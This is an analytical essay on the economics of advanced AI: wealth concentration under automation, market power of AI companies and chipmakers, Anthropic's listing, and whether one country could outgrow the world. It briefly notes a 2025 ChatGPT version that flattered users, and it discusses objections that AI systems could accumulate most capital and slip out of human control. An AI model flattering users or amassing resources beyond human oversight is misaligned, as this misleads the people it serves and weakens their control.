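A house is a poor claim on automated production because it doesn't help produce chips, robots, data or energy. Rising land prices are unlikely to solve this problem, because most of a typical house's price isn't for the land itself. The median American house costs $411,000, which would also buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Part of the price is for the building, which wears out and produces only housing. In a city, much of the rest is for being near other people, which matters less once employers don't need them. Very rich people may bid up the price of a beautiful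 beach, but they won't compete for ordinary houses around Kansas City.

A house still saves its owner from paying rent, and living near other people will keep some of its value if people go on paying for human company and services. But the house won't give its owner a share of the growth in machine production.

Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95 if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and avoided sudden losses. This figure is illustrative, and it doesn't account for the later part of their argument, in which the rich pull further ahead.

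### Two families

Suppose two families start with equal wealth and live entirely on what it earns. The first earns 10 per cent a year and saves 90 per cent of that income, so its wealth grows by 9 per cent a year. The second earns 8 per cent and saves half, so its wealth grows by 4 per cent. After n years the first family is richer by a factor of

(1.09 ÷ 1.04)^n

This is about 10 after 50 years and 110 after 100. Neither family has become poorer, and the second has about 50 times its original wealth after a century.

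The difference in saving matters much more here than the difference in returns:

| How the families differ | Growth in wealth per year | Ratio after 50 years | Ratio after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving and returns | 9% and 4% | 10 | 110 |
| Saving only (both earn 10%) | 9% and 5% | 6.5 | 42 |
| Returns only (both save 90%) | 9% and 7.2% | 2.3 | 5.3 |

The example also shows why the fourth premise is necessary. If accumulation pushed the two returns down to 1 and 0.8 per cent, the first family would be only 1.6 times as rich as the second after a century. Albrecht's limit would bring the return after depreciation down to perhaps 3 to 5 per cent. Owners could not go on earning 10 per cent from ordinary machines, and more of the gains would reach customers and any workers still needed. (Albrecht thinks a tax on capital would largely fall on wages for the same reason.)

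But Albrecht's calculation assumes that all savers are equally patient. If one family is content with a 3 per cent return and another wants 5, then at a return between the two, the first keeps buying machines while the second sells them. Lower returns would slow the growth of fortunes, but the most patient families would still gradually acquire most of the capital.

There is good evidence that rich people save more. Piketty attributed this to their spending less of their income on necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt it, because the pattern continues far above the income at which anyone worries about necessities. Their argument requires only that a few people persistently save more than the rest, whatever the cause. Imas objected in conversation with Patel that people usually accumulate money to win admiration, and that the tycoons of the past ended up building libraries. Trammell replied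 that some people have always been exceptions, and that their fortunes failed to take over the economy only because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. In the Forethought essay he adds that people can compete for admiration by owning a larger stock of productive assets than their rivals, in which case the desire for status would keep the money invested.

The evidence on returns is more mixed. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, and argued that the larger ones could hire better managers and reach a wider range of investments. Among households, a study by Fagereng and colleagues suggests that returns on wealth have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses this figure to set up a model of wealth accumulation. Without redistribution,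 the simulated economy settles at a wealth Gini coefficient of about 0.63, and the richest 1 per cent of households own 24 per cent of wealth.

Concentration stops there in the simulation because wage earners keep buying shares out of their pay and people who die are replaced by newcomers with little wealth. Full automation would remove the first effect and larger inheritances would weaken the second, so concentration might not stop at the same point in an automated economy.

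The gap between the two families' returns may not last a hundred years. Wossnig assumes, in line with studies of actual households, that a household keeps 92 per cent of its advantage in returns from one year to the next, so the advantage halves about every eight years. A family that earns two points more than its neighbour today can expect this lead to add only about a quarter to its wealth over all future years. An advantage that came from the size of the fortune would last longer, because the higher returns would keep the fortune large.

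### Whether AI could give small savers the same returns

Some of that advantage comes from the fixed cost of good advice. If expert management costs $10,000 a year and adds two percentage points to returns, it pays for itself only on fortunes above $500,000. If an AI adviser does the same work for $10 a year, it pays for itself on savings above $500. Trammell and Patel expect investing talent to stop mattering in the long run, because everyone with the same budget would buy equally good advice. They add that large investors could still do better if a bigger budget bought better advice.

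Even with equally good advice, people would still choose different levels of risk. Consider an investment that either gains 60 per cent or loses 50 per cent each year, with equal chances. Its average gain is 5 per cent a year, but someone who puts all their money into it has 80 per cent of the original sum left after one good year and one bad year. Someone who keeps a sixth of their money in it, and the rest in cash, makes a small profit over the same two years. The Kelly rule, which Trammell and Patel discuss, is to take the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest over the long run. People who roughly follow it eventually own nearly everything, if they save as much as others and have access to the same investments.

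Even equal returns would only reduce the ratio in the example from 110 to 42, because the difference in saving would remain. AI advice therefore weakens the third premise without refuting it, and it does not help families who have no savings to invest.

### Private companies and Anthropic's listing

The rich may also keep an advantage because they can make investments that other people can't. A lot of economic growth comes from small firms that expand very quickly, usually while they are still private, so founders, early employees and large investors receive most of the gains. Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now. When they wrote, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but Americans could not do so through an ordinary retirement account.

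They attribute the increase mainly to the growing value of ideas and technology relative to equipment. Outsiders can inspect a factory more easily than a secret technique, and publishing the technique may destroy its value. Small investors who can't investigate offer less for the shares than large private investors do, so the company stays private. Extreme inequality would strengthen the effect, because a company would gain little by paying for a public listing to reach people who have almost no money.

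By June 2026 Trammell was less worried about this. He told Patel that private companies made up well under 20 per cent of the value of America's non-tiny companies, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list soon, and that AI might make disclosure requirements less burdensome for listed companies. He guessed that buying a small piece of the whole economy would keep getting easier.

Anthropic listed on 19 November. According to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, it offered 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion by one press estimate. Anyone with a brokerage account could now buy a share, so the public is not shut out of leading AI companies altogether.

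Public investors got in late, however. Anthropic was already worth around $1.5 trillion, so an investor who paid $83 a share will make ten times the money only if the company reaches $15 trillion. The offering covered just over 5 per cent of the company. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic was considering reserving up to a fifth of the offering for individuals. Even a full fifth would have been about $16 billion, or 1 per cent of the company.

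*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that large companies also bought shares around the listing, including Google, which spent about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and spent about $1 billion. Google's purchase gives some small savers an indirect stake in Anthropic, because index funds hold shares in Google's parent company. Trammell and Patel had noted the same effect with Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and called it only a partial remedy.

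Buyers also received a much smaller share of control than of ownership. Anthropic's filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that a company owned by seven people, including chief executive Dario Amodei, holds a single special share that gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes. A separate trust picks the board (Thoelcke, 2026, *What You'll Actually Own If You Buy Into the Anthropic IPO*). Even if millions of people bought every share on offer, they would have a claim on Anthropic's profits but could not outvote the seven.

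One listing can't establish a trend, but it does show that Trammell and Patel's claim is stronger as a complaint about when the public can buy shares than about whether it can. Lack of savings is still the larger obstacle, because households that can't afford shares gain nothing from a listing.

### Why inheritance would matter more

Most people now build wealth by saving part of their wages for retirement. Until they retire, their savings pay for equipment that makes the next generation more productive and raises its wages. Under full automation, young people could no longer catch up this way, because they would earn little to save and additional machines would not make their work much more valuable. A child's eventual wealth would depend almost entirely on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on, so education and talent could no longer lift many poor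 children past rich ones.

New businesses have also changed who is wealthy, because founders without family money can become very rich. If AI systems found and run new businesses, the owners of those systems would receive the founders' share and could leave the systems to their children.

Old fortunes have usually dissipated, which is one reason the Rockefellers don't own most of America. Patel suggests that heirs managed money badly and, before index funds existed, had no easy way to make it grow as fast as the economy. Today's heirs can buy index funds, and a family trust can stop them from spending the capital. AI trustees might enforce the founder's wishes even more reliably. Charitable foundations could grow this way too. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned several times as much would still grow quickly.

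Family size would work against concentration if rich families had more children. If the richer of the two families had twice as many children per parent as the poorer one for three generations, it would have eight times as many heirs, and the 110-fold gap in wealth would shrink to about 14-fold per person. Trammell and Patel still expect patience and initial wealth to matter more than birth rates, and over several centuries of compound growth they are probably right. A family that spent its fortune would have no wages to rebuild it with.

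### What the argument leaves unstated

Mowshowitz thinks the argument avoids the hardest problems by assuming that people survive, remain the main owners of capital, keep control of their investments even though AI systems are far cleverer than they are, and can rely on the law to protect fortunes of any size. He argues that if AI systems could own property, those that pursued the best returns would get them, and AIs would end up with the capital. He finds it odd that Trammell and Patel consider charitable trusts as possible owners of the future but not AIs.

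Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, raised the same objection in a comment on their essay. Rapid technological change creates new kinds of capital, and AI systems would probably recognise their value before people did. An heir whose fund held only older kinds of capital could miss most of the growth. On this view, the human share of capital falls towards zero, and it makes little difference which humans were rich at the start.

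These objections undermine Trammell and Patel's prediction that today's richest people, or their heirs, will own nearly everything. They cast less doubt on the process by which ownership concentrates, because an AI that never dies, spends little and reinvests almost all its income is the kind of saver that the two-family example favours.

Mowshowitz also denies that unequal wealth is bad in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he thinks people are often right to fear inequality because wealth leads to power. Trammell and Patel share that worry, so they want to spread ownership of capital as well as the income from it.

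## Whether a few AI companies keep the gains

Buying shares in AI companies gives people part of the gains from AI only if those companies keep the gains. Competition could pass most of them to customers, as Barr suggested, and suppliers of chips and computing could take much of the rest. Much of the argument is about whether advanced AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several can. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

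C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for any division of the work between two firms. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and answering everyone's questions costs another $40 billion. One firm can do it all for $50 billion. Two firms that each train a model and serve half the customers spend $60 billion, so the second firm adds a fifth to the bill. If the market grows tenfold, one firm spends $410 billion and two spend $420 billion. One is still cheaper, but the difference hardly matters.

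### The case for a natural monopoly

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued early on that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. Training them costs a lot and running them costs little, so the average cost falls as a company gains customers. One company can also adapt a general model to many uses more cheaply than separate companies can build a model for each. Scarce chips, data and skilled researchers make entry harder still. Vipra and Korinek worried that a dominant model company could extend its power to the products other firms build on its model. Because AI may be useful in almost any kind of work, such a company might end up competing for the whole economy.

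The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman also describe a feedback loop in which a popular model collects more data from its users, the company trains on that data, and the improved model attracts more users. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarizes this argument and then disputes it. A newer version of the argument relies on research instead of user data. A company whose AI can do AI research gets to use it first, and may improve its next model faster than rivals can.

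Vipra and Korinek's forecast, which allowed for either a single leading producer or a small number of them, has held up fairly well. In 2023 the main developers at the frontier were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goldstein and Salib name the same three in 2026, with xAI as a possible fourth. OpenAI was clearly ahead in mid-2023, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Vipra and Korinek also correctly expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

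### Are training costs high enough to keep rivals out?

Goldstein and Salib reply that fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. They suggest that OpenAI spent about $1 billion training GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion a year answering users, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. This is better read as an argument that the saving from having a single firm is too small to exclude competitors. It doesn't refute natural monopoly, because any fixed cost makes one firm cheaper than several if each answer costs the same to produce.

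But $1 billion understates the fixed costs, because an AI company also has to pay for experiments, failed training runs and its next model. In *AI利润格局*, the journalist 高 reports an August 2026 estimate by the bank Barclays that training takes about 48 per cent of AI companies' revenue, or about $66 billion of the $137 billion Barclays forecasts for 2026. The bank expects the share to fall to 30 per cent by 2028 but revenue to reach $690 billion, so training spending would still triple. Companies spend more on training as the market grows because a better model wins customers, so a bigger market doesn't automatically make room for more firms at the frontier.

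Goldstein and Salib's argument is stronger on running costs. They imagine a factory that makes ping-pong balls very cheaply until it reaches capacity, after which a second firm can build the next factory just as cheaply. Software has no such limit, but the servers it runs on do. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic bought a lot of compute at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 and disclosed that it cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts. While compute is this scarce, a company that grows quickly may pay more to serve its newest customers than its older ones.

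Goldstein and Salib's best argument is that followers can catch up cheaply. Training methods improve so fast that the cost of reaching a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years. Ability also rises slowly with compute. If a model's error were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a rival with a tenth of the compute would have only 12 per cent more error. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. By late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a much better one, V3, for just over $5 million, although that figure excludes the research that made the cheap training run possible.

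### How far behind the followers are

Raschka measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind commercial ones. The lag is the number of days since a commercial model first matched the open-weight model's score on a general index. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130, so these figures show no clear trend since 2024.

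Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. All these measures cover only released models, and Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased ones.

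A few more months ahead of free models can make a large difference to an AI company's profits. Suppose a company spends $10 billion training a model, which then earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until an equally good free model appears. With a four-month lead the company loses $2 billion, and with an eight-month lead it makes $6 billion.

Many customers keep paying for closed models even when a cheaper open model is about as good. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude's manner or find it better at code, while others prefer ChatGPT, so several companies can survive even if one is better on average. This is a good argument against a monopoly, but it also implies that each company can charge its loyal customers more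 than it could in a perfectly competitive market. Security disputes over Chinese models could give the closed companies a further advantage.

### User data and the reward for innovation

Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data creates a strong feedback loop, because companies now improve models mainly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts hard problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This method depends more on well-designed problems than on a large store of conversations. Training too much on what users like can even do harm, as OpenAI discovered in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT began flattering users too much.

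This is the least secure part of Goldstein and Salib's reply. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies could apply reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. A company whose AI agents already work inside thousands of firms could learn which attempts succeeded, while developers of models that people run on their own computers usually could not. Goldstein and Salib accept that data from real work may become important again for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

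They also defend a moderate amount of market power. If rivals could copy every model at once, nobody would recover the cost of training, while a company with no rivals would have little reason to improve. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that innovation is fastest between these extremes, and that about four leading firms with followers a few months behind may be close to ideal. Even if AI became a natural monopoly, they would not intervene for now. They particularly oppose a regulator that sets prices and quality, because nobody can predict which lines of research will work.

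That is a reasonable defence of temporary rents, but Goldstein and Salib don't calculate how much market power is ideal. The amount that produces the most innovation could also leave a few companies with a great deal of economic power.

Goldstein and Salib argue that AI companies could be huge without being very profitable. They imagine four of them in 2045, each with $10 trillion in revenue and a profit margin of 1 per cent, like a grocery chain's. The four companies' combined profit would be only 0.06 per cent of world output, which they put at $672 trillion. (Their growth rate of 10 per cent a year from today's $110 trillion would give about $740 trillion, but this doesn't affect the point.) The companies would also spend $39.6 trillion a year, mainly on compute and energy, and much of that would go to the owners of chips, data centres and power stations.

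### Where a dollar goes

Revenue is everything customers pay, profit is what remains after costs, and only part of that profit is rent. An AI company can therefore have enormous revenue and no profit, while one of its suppliers collects large rents.

*Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) assumes a 40 per cent margin for the firm that sells an AI application. If a law firm spends a dollar on the application, that would leave 60 cents for the model company. In one of Barclays' examples, a model company spends 35 per cent of its revenue on cloud computing to answer requests. Adding the 48 per cent for training brings its compute bill to about 50 of the 60 cents. The cloud provider in the example has an operating margin of 34 per cent. Assuming chips make up 60 per cent of the provider's costs, the chip maker receives about 20 cents. The last row of the table uses Nvidia's current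 margins.

| Firm | Receives | Pays out | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application firm | 100¢ | 60¢ to the model company | 40¢, before staff and marketing |
| Model company | 60¢ | 50¢ for compute | 10¢, before staff and marketing |
| Cloud provider | 50¢ | 20¢ for chips, 13¢ for other costs | 17¢ operating profit |
| Chip maker | 20¢ | 5¢ to make the chips, 2¢ for research and other costs | 13¢ operating profit |

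These figures are rough because they combine estimates from different sources. If the law firm subscribed directly to the model company, the first row would disappear. Tunguz's own division looks more favourable to the firms near the customer, with 92 per cent of gross profit going to companies that make applications, rent out AI chips or run models. But that figure does not subtract the chips' loss of value, which is one of the largest costs of renting them out.

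### What the companies' accounts show

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan reports that the costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, so prices are under some pressure but have not collapsed.

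Anthropic's operating loss is weak evidence that it lacks market power. Barclays estimates that AI companies' margins on answering paying users' requests rose from under 20 per cent in 2025 to between 50 and 65 per cent or more in 2026. The margin on direct sales to software developers is above 80 per cent, partly because the companies raised list prices. Goldstein and Salib's example of falling prices comes from 2025, when OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its o3 model and then $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. Falling prices are compatible with high margins because a given level of ability gets cheaper while the newest models sell for far more than they cost to run.

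The companies then spend most of that margin on training the next model. In 2026, frontier companies seem to compete as much by spending on compute as by cutting prices, so suppliers receive much of the gains that customers might have had. Barclays does expect margins to fall as competition increases and compute becomes easier to get.

Long contracts strengthen the suppliers' position. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If demand fell, Anthropic's shareholders would lose money before its suppliers did.

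### Power in chips, clouds and standards

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October, with a gross margin of 74.8 per cent. Its operating income was $77.5 billion, about four and a half times Anthropic's entire revenue. Some of that income is a fair reward for past research and risk. But if an operating margin of 20 per cent would have been enough to persuade Nvidia to supply the same chips, it needed only $48 billion in revenue, and the other $68 billion was rent.

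Competition between AI models doesn't reduce these rents and may increase them. People use more AI when models are cheaper, and open-weight models need chips too. Nvidia also benefits from controlling a standard. Developers have written AI software for its CUDA platform for years, so switching to another company's chips is costly. Huxiu's *一万亿美元砸向AI，真正赚到钱的只有这三类公司* (2026) describes CUDA as a kind of operating system on which the whole industry pays a tax. It puts gross margins at 66 per cent for TSMC, which manufactures the chips, and at 75 to 85 per cent for makers of the specialised memory they need. Memory margins may not last, because producers have repeatedly responded to high prices by building too many factories.

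Goldstein and Salib analyse only the market for models. In a note, they agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated, but they take no position on what will happen there. AMD, Intel and Google are all trying to take business from Nvidia. Its gross margin is very high and is forecast to fall slightly next quarter, to 71 to 72 per cent, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The cloud providers look more vulnerable, because Anthropic is building its own infrastructure and Barclays expects the three largest to start losing AI companies' business in 2028.

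Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models. Vipra and Korinek feared that model companies would extend their power to neighbouring markets, but in this case a chip maker is extending its power.

### What would let one company pull away for good

AI that does AI research is the most plausible way for one company to pull far ahead of its rivals, because the company can use a new model internally before selling it. But faster research doesn't by itself make the lead longer. If a follower reaches every level of ability four months after the leader, it also gets an equally good AI researcher four months later and speeds up in the same way, so it stays four months behind.

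If AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months leaves a larger gap in ability. Mozilla's estimates imply that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means the leader can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean tasks 4.6 times as long. A company might do something decisive with such an advantage, even if it lasted only a few months.

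Automated research may not keep accelerating. If each doubling of ability makes research 2^a times as productive but makes the next doubling 2^b times as hard, the time between doublings changes by a factor of 2^(b − a). If a is 1.2 and b is 1, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If a is 1 and b is 1.2, each takes 15 per cent longer. Nobody knows a or b well. Experiments also need compute, however many AI researchers are available to design them.

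To pull away permanently, a company would need an advantage that its followers could not acquire a few months later. Compute is the most likely one. A leader that used its early profits to secure most new chips could run more experiments than rivals whose AI was equally good. It could also keep its best models private so that nobody could study or imitate them. But it would then lose the sales that pay for the chips, unless it used the models to run its own businesses. A company that succeeded at this might start to outgrow the rest of the economy.

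For a few AI companies to keep the gains, other companies and governments would have to let them. Nvidia has good reason to refuse, because a chip maker with only one large customer has little bargaining power. Google depends less on others' consent because it designs its own chips, owns a cloud business and develops frontier models. But its models would still have to be good enough to justify the trouble of switching for its rivals' customers.

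*How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models has widened since January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out. If it keeps widening, the leading companies will be able to charge high prices for longer. But three or four of them would still be competing, so a lasting oligopoly is more likely than a monopoly unless one of them pulls ahead of the others.

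## Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A company that pulled ahead of its rivals would still be a small part of the world economy, whereas the United States already produces about a quarter of world output. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the country leading in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anybody or breaking international norms. He calls the argument speculative and holds his conclusions tentatively.

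Davidson worries that such a country would have a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term for a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A country could have this advantage and choose never to use it.

A larger economy alone does not enable one country to dominate another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either, because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. A big enough lead in technology might eventually neutralise those weapons, but that doesn't follow from economic growth alone.

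### Growth that speeds up with size

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, their relative size doesn't change. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and at equal growth rates it still would be in a century.

Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the world's growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. Growth sped up through a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke from about 1880, when people in richer countries had fewer children as output rose, and the growth rate in the leading economies soon levelled off. AI could restore the loop if an economy could turn its output into more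 AI workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give a condition for this. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent and technology stays the same. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates if

β + r > 1

They take r to be about 0.32. As long as production needs people, β is roughly capital's share of income, say 0.4, so β + r is 0.72. Doubling capital and research raises output by only 65 per cent, and growth fades unless the number of workers grows too. If AI systems can do everyone's work, they count as capital and β rises to about 1. Doubling capital and research then multiplies output by 2.5. The economy has proportionately more to reinvest each time, so it grows faster and faster.

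Davidson illustrates what this could do to relative sizes with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is an economy's initial output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. If k is 0.001, an economy with an initial output of 60 grows at 6 per cent a year at first, and one with an initial output of 40 grows at 4 per cent.

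| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 6.7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 93% |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, eight years and four months later. The delay stays constant, but the gap in size widens because the amount the larger economy grows in that time keeps increasing. The same thing happens to an AI company that stays four months behind while progress speeds up.

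The equation gives the larger economy infinite output after 16 years and eight months, which is impossible. Growth would have to slow well before then, because factories take time to build and supplies of land, energy and raw materials are hard to expand quickly. If both economies stopped growing at an output of 600, the smaller one would reach that level eight years after the larger one, and the lead would disappear.

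The equation also makes a lead widen much faster than the evidence on research suggests. In the equation, the growth rate doubles each time output doubles, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's figures imply that it rises by about 25 per cent. With that weaker effect, and with the larger economy again starting at 6 per cent growth, the two economies would stand at about 173 and 99 after 15 years, giving the larger one a share of 64 per cent instead of 86. It would take about 43 years to reach 86 per cent. By then it would be over 200 times its original size, and physical limits could easily stop it before that point.

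### Why most economists expect slower growth

Most economists don't expect anything like this. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI specialists, successful forecasters and the public how fast the American economy would grow. The median answer in every group was 2.5 per cent a year. Even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the economists expected growth of only 3.5 per cent a year by 2050. Their reasons included slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies.

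On those forecasts, no country would produce more than the rest of the world combined for a very long time. If the United States grew at 3.5 per cent a year and everyone else at 2.5 per cent, the United States would take about 110 years to reach half of world output.

The model in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) helps explain the economists' caution. In it, the tasks that people still do hold back growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, after machines have taken over the last of these tasks.

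The disagreement is therefore largely about the last tasks to be automated. In their review of the theoretical models, Trammell and Korinek find that completely automating production would raise growth dramatically, even without automating research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy that automates all software research and only 5 per cent of other research, and growth becomes explosive within six years.

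Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance this century of widespread automation followed by growth above 30 per cent a year. In one calculation, they assume that a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, so that an AI system equal to one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could then grow by more than 30 per cent a year without any new ideas. This result is sensitive to the brain estimate. The lowest one that Restrepo cites is ten times higher, which would raise the cost to $150,000 per AI worker, and the economy would have to save its entire income to grow that fast. Cheaper chips or more efficient software would reduce the saving required.

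The economists' forecasts are a good reason not to treat explosive growth as the default. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do every task, because in the survey's most advanced scenario machines still can't do quite all of them. Even if world growth accelerated sharply, one country would outgrow the rest only if the others could not share in the faster growth.

### Trade and the need for more than half

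Countries share in each other's growth partly through trade. Two countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy of their combined size, so growth depends on the size of the trading group. If the United States had an output of 25 and the other countries, trading among themselves, had a combined output of 75, the same equation with the same k would give 36 for the United States and 750 for the others after 12 years. The American share would fall from 25 to under 5 per cent.

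Davidson concludes that a country or group can outgrow the others only if it starts with more than half of world output. It could then outgrow them even without trade, so it could hold out for good terms on any trade it wanted. A country with a quarter of world output can't reach half by holding out in the same way, because its share would shrink if the talks failed.

Davidson thinks a lead in AI might still take the United States past half of world output, as industrial technology raised Britain's share. He says in a footnote that Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. Multiplying the American share of 25 per cent by eight would give an impossible 200 per cent, so he instead multiplies the ratio of American output to output elsewhere. Raising that ratio from 1:3 to 8:3 would give the United States about 73 per cent of world output.

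The arithmetic is correct, but the period starts too early. Angus Maddison's historical estimates, in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.*, do show roughly an eightfold rise, but much of it came before the Industrial Revolution. Britain's share of world output was already 2.9 per cent in 1700 and reached 9.1 per cent in 1870, so its output rose from 3 to 10 per cent of the rest of the world's, a factor of about 3.4. The same factor would give the United States a slim majority of world output, at 53 per cent, but would raise China's share only from 20 to 46 per cent.

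Britain did not stay ahead either. Broadberry's *British Economic Growth and Development* finds that British output per person grew by only 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870. Other countries had begun to copy Britain's industrial methods by the late 19th century, and the United States had overtaken it in income per person by the early 20th, though Broadberry attributes this more to Americans leaving agriculture.

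A group of allies could pass half of world output without any such rise. By Davidson's count, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together hold about 50.5 per cent, so the group would lose its majority if Australia, with 1.5 per cent, left. The count also uses market exchange rates. Price-adjusted figures are a better guide to production, and on those the American share alone is about ten points lower, which would leave the group well short of half.

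### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A country with more than half of world output would still need foreign suppliers. No country can make advanced chips alone. Even TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print them. If the United States stopped trading with everyone, it would have to rediscover much of what these companies know.

Davidson imagines that a complete break with the rest of the world cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that began with 60 per cent of world output would still have 60 per cent and would still pull away. He also thinks fast growth would soon make up the loss. An economy that doubled every year would recover in 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. At today's growth of about 3 per cent a year, recovery would take 37 years, so the country would have to wait until growth was already extremely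 fast before breaking away, or reduce its dependence gradually.

His example also assumes that everyone loses equally. If the leader's output fell by two-thirds and everyone else's by half, economies of 60 and 40 would both end up at 20, and the leader would no longer have a majority. A leading country that depended heavily on a few foreign companies could well lose more than the rest of the world.

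Davidson later suggested that ASML could demand a large part of the gains from working with the leading country's AI, because it could wait six months and deal with the next country instead. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought that a company with superhuman AI could get around ASML by buying it, hiring its staff or paying its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson replied that this would still take many months, which might use up most of the leader's head start.

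### Whether other countries could copy the technology

Davidson takes technological diffusion more seriously than any other objection. The leader has to make new discoveries itself, which is slow and expensive, while other countries can buy the product and take it apart. Copying helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. DeepSeek copied and improved on American training methods to build R1. OpenAI made its o1 model easier to imitate just by publishing a graph of how its performance rose with more computing time.

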